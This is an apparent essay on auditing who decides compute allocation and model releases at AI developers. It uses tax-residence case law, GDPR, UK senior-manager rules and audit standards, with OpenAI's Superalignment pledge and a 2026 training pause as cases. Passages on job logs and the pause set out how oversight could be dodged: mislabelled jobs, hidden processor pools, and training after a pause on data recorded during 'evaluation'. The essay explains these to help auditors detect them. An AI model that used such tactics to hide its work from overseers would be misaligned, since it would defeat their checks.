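Ron and Gail Wood wanted to sell their chain of greetings-card shops. To reduce the tax, their advisers at Price Waterhouse arranged for a company in the British Virgin Islands to sell just under half of the business to a Dutch company, Eulalia, which would sell it on to the real buyer. Eulalia agreed to pay £23.7 million in July 1996 and resold the shares in October for nearly £30.8 million. The plan worked only if Eulalia resided outside Britain. The Inland Revenue said it resided in Britain, and assessed the couple for about £12.3 million in tax.

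Eulalia's only managing director was a trust company belonging to the Dutch bank ABN AMRO. Price Waterhouse drafted the July agreement, including the price, and two ABN AMRO representatives signed it. The tribunal that first heard the case found no evidence in the extensive files that ABN AMRO had asked how the £23.7 million price was set or had taken advice on it. It concluded that ABN AMRO had signed as a formality without making a real decision, which in its view needed "some minimum level of information".

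The High Court reversed this, and the Court of Appeal upheld the reversal in *Wood & Anor v Inspector of Taxes* (2006). Lord Justice Chadwick distinguished an outsider who proposes, advises and influences from one who dictates. In passages that the Court of Appeal quoted again in 2020, he reasoned that ABN AMRO's representatives had signed the documents and so must have decided to sign them. Nobody had produced evidence that Price Waterhouse dictated the decision, and he thought it improbable that a major bank would let a client's advisers do so. He added that ill-informed decisions "remain management decisions".

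The burden of proof also mattered. The Woods had to show that the assessment was wrong, and they produced the documents, called the Price Waterhouse partners as witnesses, and cited the Dutch tax authority's view that ABN AMRO managed Eulalia. The Court of Appeal agreed with the High Court judge that the Revenue then had to offer some positive evidence that Eulalia was controlled from Britain, and it had none. Accountancy Age's *Taxman hit by Dutch residency blow* reported that the House of Lords refused to hear a further appeal.

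If an auditor applied this reasoning to an AI developer, a safety committee that approved a release without reading the test results would still count as having made the decision. The auditor could also fault the committee for deciding badly, but that would be a separate finding requiring different evidence.

### Bywater: directors who only kept the paperwork

In *Bywater Investments Limited & Ors v Commissioner of Taxation* (2016), the High Court of Australia considered four companies that profited from trading shares on the Australian stock exchange and claimed to reside abroad. Three had directors in Switzerland. The fourth, Hua Wang Bank, was incorporated in Samoa, and most of its directors worked for a local firm that supplies such services, according to the summary that accompanied the judgment.

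Two of the Swiss-run companies had minutes of directors' meetings in Neuchâtel. Their main director, Peter Borgas, testified that he owned the companies' parent and made all their commercial decisions, and the companies produced a volume of documents to support him. The trial judge found that Borgas was lying and that the documents had been "falsely contrived". He concluded that nothing happened in Neuchâtel "but the generation of pieces of paper", and that a Sydney man, Vanda Gould, owned and ran everything.

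In *Hua Wang Bank Berhad v Commissioner of Taxation* (2014), a Federal Court of Australia judge gave a lot of weight to a Cayman Islands deed, which recorded that the shares in the parent company belonged to Gould and that a nominee would deal with them as he directed. The parent's articles also let Gould appoint new members, who could then remove and appoint directors. The judge noted the smaller detail that Gould was looking after Borgas's travel arrangements, and inferred from it that Gould was conducting the litigation for himself, while Borgas's role was "to turn up when requested".

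The Samoan directors are a more useful example for AI because they really did document the transactions and move the money. But they knew nothing about the businesses to which the bank was supposedly lending, and took no interest in whether those businesses would repay, so they had no basis for refusing a loan. One could likewise ask whether the people who approve a model release have the information they would need to refuse it.

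The High Court of Australia unanimously dismissed the companies' appeals. The companies had argued that a court should look beyond a company's formal organs only if an outsider has a legal right to give the directors orders or ignores the board entirely. Otherwise, they said, tax would depend on what directors were thinking, become unpredictable and lead to more litigation. Four of the five judges held in a joint judgment that a company's residence is not determined by where its board meets if the board acts as "a puppet or cypher". They also questioned why an outsider should count as usurping the board if he takes decisions without a board meeting, but not if the directors meet to act out his decisions. They said Australian courts should not follow Wood v Holden if it meant that a board abroad could carry out directions without considering them.

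The worry about predictability is reasonable, but Bywater didn't really test it. Gould had worked hard to hide his role, so the judges had little difficulty classifying it.

### Development Securities: careful directors who did not choose

The board in the British case of 2020 is the closest of these to an ordinary committee, because its directors were conscientious and no judge accused them of acting improperly. A property group wanted to increase its tax losses using a scheme devised by PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC). Three new subsidiaries in Jersey would take options to buy assets from the group for far more than they were worth, with the parent company's money. On PwC's early figures, the subsidiaries would pay about £62 million for assets worth about £35 million. The scheme depended on the subsidiaries being resident in Jersey when they bought the assets. British directors would take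 over afterwards.

Each Jersey board had three local professionals and the group's company secretary. The first meeting ran from about 11 am to 4 pm, with a break for lunch. The directors called PwC about stamp duty, took legal advice in Britain and Jersey, and found a discrepancy in the option agreements. They approved the options on 25 June 2004 and exercised them on 12 July. The Jersey directors resigned on 20 July, less than six weeks after the companies were formed.

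The tribunal that heard the witnesses nevertheless found that the parent had decided. It relied heavily on handwritten notes by Anne Hembry, the administrator who attended the meetings. The typed minutes of the June meeting referred to the parent's approval, but Hembry had written that the directors would sign "upon receipt of instruction" from the parent. Her notes also contained nothing about whether the deal was a good idea for the subsidiaries or for the group. The directors all considered her an accurate note-taker, and the tribunal thought it unlikely that she would have left out a discussion of something so important, so it concluded that there had been none. It dismissed the phrase "after consideration" in the minutes as formulaic.

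It also noticed an error that no director had picked up when the resolution came before them. The parent's board, meeting at 6.30 am on 12 July, minuted that it had already received requests for money from the subsidiaries, but the subsidiaries sent those requests later that day.

An appeal tribunal reversed the decision, citing the long meeting and the queries as proof that the directors had applied their minds. The Court of Appeal then restored the original result. Lord Justice Newey accepted that the directors understood the scheme and cared about its legality, but he considered this consistent with the finding that they had not engaged with the decision itself. The court also said that they had done nothing improper. Lord Justice David Richards added that directors of a solvent subsidiary may comply with a lawful instruction from its parent, assuming that Jersey law resembles English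 law on this.

### Where influence becomes instruction

The three judges agreed on the outcome but not on the principle. Lord Justice Nugee had "very considerable reservations". He thought the only question was whether the directors made the decision, and that an instruction from the parent explained why they made it but didn't show that they hadn't made it. Lord Justice David Richards thought that if the parent had given an instruction, it inevitably followed that the parent had made the decision. Lord Justice Newey declined to comment on Nugee's doubts.

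The companies had also not filed a respondent's notice, which they needed to defend the appeal tribunal's result on other grounds, so the judges considered only whether the tribunal's reasons were sound. Hughes and Kanczula (2021) argue in *Court of Appeal's decision in Development Securities plc* that this significantly weakens the judgment as a guide to where the law draws the line.

The disagreement would matter in a fairly ordinary AI case. Suppose an American developer instructs the board of its Irish subsidiary to approve the release of a model in Europe. The directors obtain a legal opinion, correct two mistakes in the contracts and vote in favour, but never discuss whether the risk is acceptable. The parent made the decision under David Richards's approach, but the Irish board made it under Nugee's, because its members understood what they were approving.

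Everyone accepted that the Jersey directors would have refused an unlawful deal, but the tribunal said that checking whether an action is lawful is only "one limited aspect" of deciding whether to take it. The Irish board would therefore gain little by proving that it would have refused an unlawful release. A committee with a real veto on legal grounds may have no say in anything else, so an auditor has to ask on what grounds it has actually refused or changed a proposal.

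The tribunal also considered when the decision was still open. It wasn't surprised that nobody discussed the merits on 12 July, since there was no point in taking out the options without intending to use them. The time for that discussion was before 25 June. Similarly, if a developer's compute plan has already settled whether a model will be released, an auditor should look for the discussion at the planning stage rather than at the launch meeting.

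### Main establishment under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) uses a similar test to determine which national regulator takes the lead in overseeing a company. A company that handles personal data in several EU countries can deal mainly with the regulator, known as its lead authority, in the country where it has its "main establishment". Under Article 4(16), this is the company's central administration in the EU, unless another of its EU offices decides the purposes and means of using the data (roughly, why and how) and has the power to have those decisions implemented. In that case, the other office is the main establishment.

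In Opinion 04/2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings the national regulators together, concluded that a European headquarters counts as a company's main establishment only if it decides the purposes and means of processing personal data and has the power to have those decisions implemented. If people outside the EU take those decisions, the company has no main establishment and each national regulator can act separately. The company must prove that its headquarters qualifies, and regulators may examine the facts and reject its claim.

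The GDPR also requires that the office making decisions have the power to get them implemented, which the tax cases mostly leave out. If staff in Dublin decide that a company will stop training models on Europeans' conversations, but engineers in California can carry on regardless, the Dublin office lacks that power. A regulator would want to see both the decision and the resulting change to the system. In its guidance on lead authorities, the board suggests asking where decisions receive final sign-off and where the responsible directors are. Under the regulation's recitals, as in the jute case, the location of the equipment is not decisive.

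In November 2022, after Elon Musk bought Twitter and its data protection officer left, Ireland's Data Protection Commission reportedly asked the company whether its Irish office still made decisions about personal data. The Irish company still existed, but the group's leadership in San Francisco had changed. The question was not a finding against Twitter, and the commission has continued to act as lead authority. In 2025 it opened an inquiry into the use of European users' posts to train the AI model Grok.

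Which regulator could act against OpenAI over ChatGPT depended on when the conduct took place. OpenAI had no establishment in the EU when it launched ChatGPT, so regulators in different countries could each investigate it. In February 2024 OpenAI Ireland Limited took over responsibility for European users' data. That December the Italian regulator fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's handling of personal data, and OpenAI said it would appeal. The regulator also sent its file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which had become lead authority during the investigation and could pursue any breaches that were still continuing.

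Even a well-founded claim that OpenAI's main establishment is in Ireland would show only who decides how it uses personal data. Staff in Dublin could make all of those decisions while executives in San Francisco decided when to release a model and how much compute to give it. OpenAI's Governance Framework also describes the Irish board's role in overseeing systemic risk, but verifying that role requires separate evidence.

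### Named managers and resident examiners

Under Britain's Senior Managers and Certification Regime for financial firms, which began with banks in 2016, each senior manager has a statement of responsibilities. The firm must also keep an up-to-date responsibilities map, a single document showing who is responsible for what, who reports to whom and how the firm's management fits into its wider group. Comparing the statements with the map can reveal a job that nobody holds, or one that two managers each think belongs to the other. OpenAI's published frameworks do not name whoever allocates the company's computing power, but a map of this kind would have to.

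The map is still the firm's own account of who is responsible for what. When the Financial Conduct Authority considers action against a manager, its guidance directs it to examine the manager's actual role, using evidence such as minutes, emails, recorded calls and interviews. The regulator must show that the manager was responsible for the area where the firm broke a rule and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. A manager therefore has good reason to object if the map assigns her an area that someone else controls in practice. People named in published AI frameworks have much less reason to check that their responsibilities are described accurately.

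Bank supervisors can also watch decisions as they happen. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks in the United States, has long stationed resident examiners at the largest ones. An examiner who is there all year can ask several departments the same question and may notice, well before anyone changes the policy, that managers have stopped consulting a committee. Embedding assessors at AI developers is a newer and less settled version of this practice.

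Resident examiners can still miss a great deal. In 2012 JPMorgan Chase lost about $6.2 billion on the "London Whale" derivatives trades, although examiners were working at the bank. A US Senate subcommittee found the following year that the bank had omitted important data on the portfolio from its reports to the examiners. It also found that the examiners had failed to follow up on warnings they did receive, including breaches of the bank's own risk limits.

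### What auditors test

Auditors of companies listed in the United States follow the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Under AS 2201, its standard on internal control, they test a procedure's design separately from its operation. To test the design, they check whether the procedure would work if competent people with the necessary authority followed it. Testing its operation means checking whether people did follow it, and whether the person carrying it out had that authority and competence.

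An auditor often begins with a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin to the company's accounts and using the same documents and systems as the staff. At each important step, the auditor asks the people involved what they do and what happens when something goes wrong. For an AI release, the auditor would follow the process from the first request to launch until outside users gained access. A walkthrough is usually enough to judge how the process is designed, but it is weaker evidence of how the process operates, because one release may have followed the process while others did not.

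The standard ranks methods of testing a procedure's operation from weakest to strongest: asking staff, watching them, inspecting documents, and repeating the procedure independently. Asking staff is never enough on its own. Auditors usually test a sample, and small samples can miss rare failures. If 5% of a large number of model updates went out without review, an auditor who picked 25 updates at random would have about a 28% chance of finding no unreviewed ones (0.95 to the power of 25). A company with a dozen major releases a year can avoid this problem by having the auditor check all of them.

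Both tests can miss a senior executive who steps around the procedure. Auditors call this management override, and a separate PCAOB standard on fraud, AS 2401, requires work aimed at it in every audit:

- Auditors examine journal entries and other adjustments, because an executive can use them to change the accounts outside the normal process.
- They look for bias in management's estimates, partly by comparing last year's estimates with what later happened.
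- They ask for the business reason behind significant unusual transactions.

These audit tests translate fairly well to AI developers. An auditor can treat a manual change to a team's processor quota like a late journal entry, and can compare a developer's forecasts of a model's abilities with the eventual test results. Neither test would prove an override, since executives often have good reasons for exceptions, but each gives the auditor a specific person to question.

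### The strongest evidence and the limits of the comparison

| Regime | Strongest evidence | Weak evidence | Who has to prove the point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax residence | How people ran the company, with notes and deeds from the time | The company's constitution and stock phrases in minutes | The taxpayer, though strong evidence can oblige the tax authority to answer |
| GDPR main establishment | Decisions by the EU office that changed what the company did | Registration and the company's own description | The company |
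| UK senior managers | The manager's actual role, compared with the map | A job title | The regulator |
| Resident examiners | What examiners see and obtain for themselves | Summaries written by management | The bank must answer the examiners' questions, and the supervisor must justify formal penalties |
| Financial audit | Repeating the procedure independently | Answers from staff | The auditor, who must gather enough evidence for an opinion |

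The last column shows why the same file could lead to different results. If nobody can establish who approved a release, a company claiming a main establishment loses, but in a case against a senior manager, the regulator probably loses. Anyone writing a rule for AI developers would have to decide which side bears that risk.

The tax test is also less useful inside a single company. The Court of Appeal defined an outsider as someone who takes no part in the formal process, such as a board meeting. A parent company that gives orders to a subsidiary's directors fits that definition, but an OpenAI chief executive who overrules his safety advisers does not, because the company's Preparedness Framework makes him part of the process and gives him the final decision.

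An auditor's strongest method is to repeat a procedure, which works best when there is a right answer. Two accountants who recalculate an interest payment should get the same figure, but two competent safety reviewers can disagree about whether to release a model based on the same test results. A second review that reaches a different view therefore does not show that the first was a sham. An auditor can repeat the tests and check who saw the results and when, but cannot verify the judgement in the same way.

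The tax cases were also slow. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2006 on the Woods' 1996 deal, and in 2020 on the Jersey companies' 2004 asset purchases. Such delays are tolerable when the remedy is to collect unpaid tax. But a developer cannot recall model weights once it has published them, so a finding sixteen years later would come too late to affect the release.

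## How to trace who allocates compute

Compute allocation should leave better evidence than the board meetings in the tax cases, because the software that runs a large group of processors normally logs each job, the processors it used and how long it ran. But those logs cover only the last step of allocation, and the people who made the decision usually acted several steps earlier. An auditor therefore needs to know roughly how a company divides its processors before opening the logs.

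### How OpenAI divides its processors

Most of the public detail concerns OpenAI. Its president, Greg Brockman, described three levels of allocation in a 2025 interview that Business Insider reported. Top executives split computing power between research and products, the heads of research divide their share among projects, and a small team reassigns processors from day to day.

This is one executive's outline of his own company, but other accounts fit it. The Irish Times' *OpenAI’s ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (2026), a republished *Financial Times* report, says researchers apply to top executives for computing "credits". In Key Context's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, from April 2026, Brockman said OpenAI's most intense internal conversations are about allocating compute. OpenAI had just shut down video generation when he told Kantrowitz, in *OpenAI President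 Greg Brockman*, that the company would not have enough compute even for its two top priorities, a personal assistant and an AI that solves hard problems.

Brockman has also described one decision made at the top level. When OpenAI's image generator went viral in March 2025, the company didn't have enough processors to keep up. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Is Going Into the New Year With Some Real Loser Energy* quotes him saying that "we" decided to "take a bunch of compute from research and move it to our deployment", which he called sacrificing the future for the present. Nothing suggests that anyone broke a rule, and a company may reasonably put paying customers first for a few weeks. But it's unclear who "we" refers to, so an auditor would want to see the order that started the move.

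Some of OpenAI's leaders have changed since Brockman gave his outline. Fidji Simo, who was second to chief executive Sam Altman, left in July 2026 and became an adviser, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026). The Verge's *OpenAI’s executive exodus has one big winner*, from August, describes Brockman as in charge of product strategy, the consumer business and core infrastructure. In October, OpenAI put compute and infrastructure under Uday Ruddarraju, who used to run infrastructure at xAI (Constantin, *OpenAI hands its data centre and compute operation*, 2026). He reports directly to Brockman, according to India TV News' *OpenAI Compute Chief Sachin Katti to exit on November 15* (2026). Jakub Pachocki was still chief scientist in December.

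Brockman, the executive responsible for OpenAI's products, now also supervises the man who runs the hardware that products and research compete for. Brockman may not decide how that hardware is divided, since Altman is still above him and may keep that decision for himself. But a product team's request for more processors could now go from proposal to supply without leaving Brockman's part of the company. If he also approves the request, he is both managing and controlling the same decision, the combination Fama and Jensen warn about.

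There is much less evidence about how Google, Meta and Anthropic allocate compute. The Irish Times report mentions in passing that researchers at other large tech companies also have to apply to top executives, but doesn't name the companies. Anthropic delayed pretraining (the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data) of new frontier models by six weeks, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek summary of TechCrunch reporting. Anthropic has disclosed the delay but not how it made the decision, and the summary doesn't identify who decided how to use the processors in the meantime.

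### From the supply contract to the job log

Several records link the purchase of computing capacity to the running of a job, and different people can alter each one. The arrangement below is typical, though details vary between companies.

| Record | What it can show | Who can alter it | What an outside cloud provider holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply contract | Capacity ordered, and from what date | Both parties, by agreement | Its own signed copy |
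| Installed capacity | Processors delivered and working | Data centre staff | Its own inventory, invoices and power readings |
| Compute budget | The planned split for a quarter | Executives and their planners | Usually nothing |
| Team quota | How many processors a team may use at once | Administrators of the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to processors | Nothing, unless it runs the scheduler |
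| Scheduler priorities | Whose job goes first when processors are short | The same administrators | Nothing, unless it runs the scheduler |
| Job log | The account, project label, processors and times for each job | Administrators, while users often choose the label | Machine activity, and job details if it runs the scheduler |
| Emergency request | Who asked for extra capacity, and who answered | Whoever keeps the request system | Usually nothing |

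The provider's copies are valuable because the developer can't rewrite them. But they mostly cover the top of the table. If a developer rents whole machines and installs its own scheduler, the provider can confirm that 10,000 processors were drawing power in March, but not whether they were training a model, testing one or serving customers.

When a developer has several suppliers, there is also no single outside source for its total compute. *Meet the power broker of the AI age* (Goldman, 2025) reports that OpenAI leases capacity from partners such as Oracle, and India TV News mentions agreements with Amazon's cloud business and work with Microsoft and Google. An auditor who obtained records from all but one of these companies could produce figures that looked complete but left out a whole data centre. Suppliers may also have a stake in the customer. Goldman describes Nvidia as selling chips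 to OpenAI while taking equity in it, so Nvidia has an interest in OpenAI's success even though OpenAI's administrators don't control Nvidia's records.

Independent records are scarcer when a developer builds its own data centres. Constantin describes a $30 billion site in Georgia as the first that OpenAI designed and led. Outside evidence there would have to come from chip sellers, the electricity company and lenders. Some of it may be public, as when a securities filing disclosed Nvidia's guarantee of up to $105 billion in lease and power payments for an OpenAI project in Ohio. Google largely trains its models in its own data centres on chips it designed, so there may be no outside provider with a copy of the records.

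For the entries lower in the table, the main protection is a change history that administrators can't edit. A quota is often a single number in a configuration file, and the auditor needs every value it has had, with the time of each change and the account that made it.

### Making a month add up

An auditor can check the job logs against the available capacity. Suppose a developer rents 10,000 GPUs for a 30-day month, or 720 hours. It has 7.2 million GPU-hours to account for. The job logs show 6.5 million, and monitoring shows that GPUs sat idle for another 0.4 million. The remaining 0.3 million, or 4.2%, is unexplained.

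That is equivalent to every processor being missing from the logs for 30 hours, or about 417 processors being missing all month. Repairs, restarts and gaps between jobs could easily account for 30 hours on each machine. A block of 417 processors in one building that never appears in the logs looks more like a separate pool that somebody keeps outside the scheduler. There may be an innocent reason, such as engineers testing new hardware, but somebody should be able to name the person who set the pool aside.

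The gap is too small to hide a training run like the one for OpenAI's Astra model. Brockman has said that OpenAI trained Astra on more than 100,000 processors, according to 卜's *OpenAI总裁：Astra是首个“在10万块GPU上训练的模型*, a Chinese summary of an interview with him. A run of that size would use 0.3 million GPU-hours within three hours. But the missing time is not far below the 360,000 GPU-hours that a safety team with 500 processors could use in the month. It would also be enough to adapt an existing model, or to run one for staff before any review.

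A gap that stays near 4% all year is probably a quirk of measurement, but if it is normally 1% and rises to 4% in the month before a launch, the auditor has a reason to ask for the machine-level records. The auditor and the company should agree beforehand on how large a gap needs an explanation.

A perfect match would not prove much either. If a team trains a product under the label "safety research", the totals still match exactly. Job logs also usually count the processors a job reserved, whether or not it used them. A job can hold 1,000 processors all weekend while it waits for data, and only power or activity readings would reveal that they were idle.

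### From use to decision

Even an accurate log records only where compute was used, not who decided to use it there. A typical entry might record that an engineer's account started a job on 2,000 processors. The engineer may have chosen the job, or a vice-president may have asked for it.

Records of quota changes bring an auditor closer to whoever made the decision. Suppose a safety team's quota falls from 500 processors to 200 at 4.05 pm on 3 March, and the change is recorded under an infrastructure engineer's name. The engineer was probably following someone else's instruction, so the auditor looks for the original request. If the request cites the quarterly plan, the auditor checks the plan and who signed it. If the head of a product team wrote the request and nobody else approved it, that person probably made the decision. If the approval was recorded at 6.30 pm, it came after the change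 had taken effect.

OpenAI's published frameworks don't require anyone to approve moving processors beforehand, so approving a move afterward would be a breach only if the company's internal budget procedures require prior approval. If a company has no such procedures, an auditor can report who moved the processors but can't call it a breach.

Refused requests are often more informative than granted ones. An executive who grants a request may already have agreed with it, but a refusal shows that the two sides wanted different things and that one prevailed, which is close to what Aghion and Tirole mean by real authority. For example, the Irish Times reported that Jerry Tworek, who led OpenAI's work on reasoning models, wanted to study how a model could keep learning from new data. People close to him said that leadership rejected his appeals for more computing power and staff, and that this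 ended in a stand-off with Pachocki. Others familiar with the dispute said that Pachocki disagreed with Tworek's scientific approach and thought the existing design of language models was more promising. Tworek left OpenAI in January 2026.

If those accounts are right, the chief scientist had real authority over this part of the research budget, as we would expect from Brockman's outline. The refusal helps show where the decision was made, but it is not evidence of misconduct, because refusing projects on scientific grounds is part of a chief scientist's job.

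A count of refused compute requests leaves out teams that have stopped asking. A safety team with no refusals in a year may have received all the compute it wanted, or it may have given up asking early on. Its research plans would help show which, especially if early drafts include experiments that were dropped before anyone requested compute for them.

### The Superalignment pledge

The best-known dispute over compute allocation at an AI developer involved OpenAI's Superalignment team, which kept asking for compute. OpenAI announced the team in July 2023 to look for ways to control AI systems smarter than people, and said it would commit "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four ..." to the effort. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist at the time, led the team with Jan Leike, a longtime OpenAI researcher. Both left in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the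 team and reassigned its roughly 25 remaining members.

A few days later, *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024, *Fortune*) reported that the team had never received close to 20%, citing about half a dozen people familiar with its work. They said that OpenAI reassessed its compute budget every quarter and always gave the team far less than promised. Between budget meetings, researchers could apply for "flex" compute, meaning processors beyond their budget, but leadership routinely turned the team's applications down.

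The sources said that Bob McGrew, then vice-president of research, told the team about these refusals, but that others, including chief technology officer Mira Murati, took part in the decisions. An auditor who looked only at the name on each refusal would have identified McGrew but not the others involved.

Kahn's sources disagreed about when the compute shortage began. Five said it got worse after November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman and then reinstated him under pressure from staff. Sutskever had voted for the dismissal and never returned to work, so the team lost the one member with enough standing to win arguments over compute. Another source said the shortage had existed from the start. If the five are right, the team's share depended on Sutskever's influence, and the public pledge had little effect on the budget. Comparing the team's quarterly quotas from July 2023 to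 May 2024 with the dates of its refused requests would probably show which account is right.

Leike supported part of the story under his own name, writing that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute", but in the posts Kahn quotes he gave no percentage. Kahn's sources stayed anonymous because they feared losing their jobs or their shares in the company. OpenAI's exit agreements at the time allowed it to take back the vested equity of former staff who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision and that OpenAI had never used it. Because the sources are anonymous, readers cannot judge what each person saw first-hand.

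OpenAI, McGrew and Murati did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment. In a public reply to Leike, Altman and Brockman thanked him, wrote that OpenAI needed to "keep elevating our safety work", and described an approach that would put more weight on testing models under development than on theoretical methods for controlling future ones. In the passages Kahn quotes, they neither confirm nor deny the shortfall. Several people gave consistent accounts, one of them partly on the record, which makes the allegation fairly credible. Usage records could have settled it, but Kahn doesn't cite any.

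### A fifth of what, and when

Someone would have had to decide what OpenAI's 20% compute pledge meant before records alone could show whether the company had kept it. One of Kahn's sources said OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, and mentioned three possibilities: 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year at first, with most of the total in the fourth year.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had secured 25,000 processors in July 2023. Running them all for a year would give 219 million GPU-hours. The three readings then require the following amounts, in millions of GPU-hours:

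| Reading | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% every year | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 43.8 | 175.2 |
| 5% every year | 10.95 | 10.95 | 10.95 | 10.95 | 43.8 |
| 2% for three years, then the rest | 4.38 | 4.38 | 4.38 | 30.66 | 43.8 |

A team that received 4 million GPU-hours in its first year would have had less than a tenth of the compute it was due on the top row, a little over a third on the middle row, and almost all of it on the bottom row. OpenAI could therefore have argued in May 2024 that it wasn't yet late, although disbanding the team made a large final allocation hard to believe in. It could also have argued that it had promised the compute to an effort rather than a team, so safety work elsewhere in the company counted.

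The pledge also depends on which total the 20% is measured against. If the company had secured 25,000 processors when it made the promise, 20% would be 5,000. If it later had 200,000, those 5,000 would be only 2.5%. The company could keep its promise for all four years while safety research fell to an eighth of its original share. The words "secured to date" seem to fix the total at July 2023, so anyone who read the pledge as a fifth of OpenAI's computing power from then on misread it.

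This matters because OpenAI's capacity has grown quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI says it could have grown even faster* gives the company's own figures, measured by electrical power: 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and a projected 1.9 in 2025. A fifth of the 2023 figure is 0.04 gigawatts, or about 2% of the projected 2025 figure. Power is only a rough stand-in for processors, because newer chips do more work with the same electricity.

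"Secured" is ambiguous too. A company might have 25,000 processors running and a signed contract for 75,000 more. If only the running processors count as secured, 20% means 5,000 processors, but if the contract counts too, it means 20,000. OpenAI could have avoided most of this ambiguity by publishing a number of GPU-hours for each quarter and a list of the teams whose work counted towards it.

### Labels and automatic rules

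Which work counts as safety depends partly on how people label it, and they can disagree in good faith. Training a chatbot to refuse requests for bomb-making instructions, for example, makes it both safer and fit to sell. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the Irish Times' suggestion that the company was neglecting long-term work, and said that "long-term, foundational research" still took most of its compute and investment. Over the same period, researchers outside language models reportedly had requests for compute refused. Chen's statement and those reports could both be true if a large language-model run counts as foundational research.

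Brockman has likewise said that a lot of compute went into safety and alignment for Astra, according to 卜's summary, which quotes him but gives no figure. OpenAI's new monitoring system alone could make such a figure large. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, specifies that the 20% overhead applies to the work the system covers, so monitoring takes 20 of every 120 GPU-hours there, or about 17%. OpenAI could therefore truthfully say that a sixth of the compute in these areas goes to safety, even if safety researchers received none. The monitoring may well be worth the money, but it would not have given the Superalignment team what it was asking for.

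An auditor can check the labels on compute jobs by picking jobs at random and reading their code, or by tracing how their outputs were later used. If a job labelled "safety research" produced a version of a model that later went to customers, the label was incomplete at best. The auditor should agree on the categories with the company before seeing the compute totals.

Automatic rules can deprive a team of processors without anyone refusing its request. Suppose a company has 10,000 processors and gives research a quota of 6,000, products 4,000 and safety 1,000. The quotas total 11,000, which works as long as teams leave at least 1,000 unused. When every team needs its full quota, the scheduler is 1,000 processors short and applies its priority rules. If safety ranks last, it gets nothing, even though its quota hasn't changed and the request system shows no refusal. Whoever set the ranking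 made that decision, perhaps a year earlier and to solve a different problem.

Many schedulers can interrupt a low-priority job to make room for a more urgent one. If a safety test needs four days and last saved its progress on day one, an interruption on day three wastes two days of computing. Those hours would still appear in the log as the safety team's usage. The auditor should therefore count finished experiments as well as GPU-hours.

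Unlike a safety committee's judgement, these rules are easy to test by repetition, because the software should produce much the same result each time it is given the same queue of jobs and the same rules. The auditor can replay a busy week, then replay it with safety work given the same priority as product work. If the safety team gets 50 processors in the first replay and 900 in the second, the ranking was holding it back, and the configuration file's history should show who chose that ranking. The auditor also needs a separate list of the jobs that administrators manually moved to the front, because the rules would not predict them.

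### Checking the August 2026 pause

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused "some aspects" of its training for two weeks because of the Hugging Face breach and strong results from internal tests of Astra (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). According to Constantin, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning on its latest "deployment-bound" models while it strengthened its research systems and tried to break into them. Its largest planned frontier run was still on hold when it made the announcement, and it was running smaller training jobs and evaluations to test its safeguards.

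OpenAI's claim covers only one kind of training, one group of models and one period, and each limit needs its own evidence. OpenAI never promised to leave its machines idle, so finding them in use would not disprove the claim. The group of models is the easiest limit to adjust. OpenAI would need to produce a list of its deployment-bound models from before the pause, because it could otherwise have reclassified a model when the pause began and kept training it.

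The job logs should then show that reinforcement learning on the listed models stopped for 14 days. If those runs had been using 20,000 GPUs, the pause freed 6.72 million GPU-hours (20,000 GPUs × 336 hours), which must appear in the logs as idle time or under other labels. If most of them appear as "evaluation", the auditor should look more closely. Evaluation and reinforcement learning can look alike in a usage log because in both a model attempts tasks repeatedly, but only reinforcement learning changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. The auditor could compare digital fingerprints of the saved weights from before and after the pause to see whether a given copy had changed, and search for new files from those two weeks to help catch copies under other names.

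A company could still exploit a loophole by recording a model's attempts during "evaluation" and training on them after the pause. It would have kept its word but lost less time than the announcement implied. There is no evidence that OpenAI did this, but an auditor could check whether any later training run used data from those two weeks.

A run on hold is harder to verify than a run that stopped, because a job that never started leaves no log. The evidence has to come from plans, such as a reservation of processors or a start date in the quarterly budget. If OpenAI's July plan had the run starting on 10 August, the hold delayed it, but if the planned start was in October, the hold had not yet delayed anything when it was announced. Verifying Anthropic's six-week delay also requires comparing it with an earlier plan. According to InfoCom, Anthropic said it decided on the delay independently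 of any security incidents.

Cloud providers could help only a little, because power readings may barely have changed if OpenAI gave the freed processors other work. Outsiders also couldn't infer a pause from the pace of OpenAI's progress. The company has published a record of its models' perplexity scores, which measure how well a model predicts text, but InfoCom reports that the scores come from OpenAI's internal code and that third parties can't verify them. Pachocki himself says the measure also misses improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Reinforcement learning is a common way to get those improvements, so the perplexity curve could look much the same with or without a pause in reinforcement learning.

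The logs may also show who stopped the runs. A hardware failure and a deliberate order leave different traces, and the auditor should be able to trace an order from the account that cancelled the jobs to the person who gave the instruction. Pachocki and Brockman both endorsed the pause in public posts, but the posts don't show that either of them ordered it. The auditor should also look for the order to resume, because if safety staff asked for the pause and a product executive ended it, the executive made the final decision.

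OpenAI later announced a broader pause that, according to InfoCom, covers both training and evaluation of its most capable models. This pause should be easier to check because an auditor would not have to distinguish training from evaluation.

Verifying the August pause depends entirely on the records OpenAI kept. The outside evaluators it has since let in signed up only in November, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and one of them will study its largest reinforcement learning run. In the same month, OpenAI's *Safety* news page listed a tool called Control Room, "a new way to track and stop AI workloads". If the tool records who stopped and restarted each job, the next pause will be much easier to check.

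## How to trace a deployment decision
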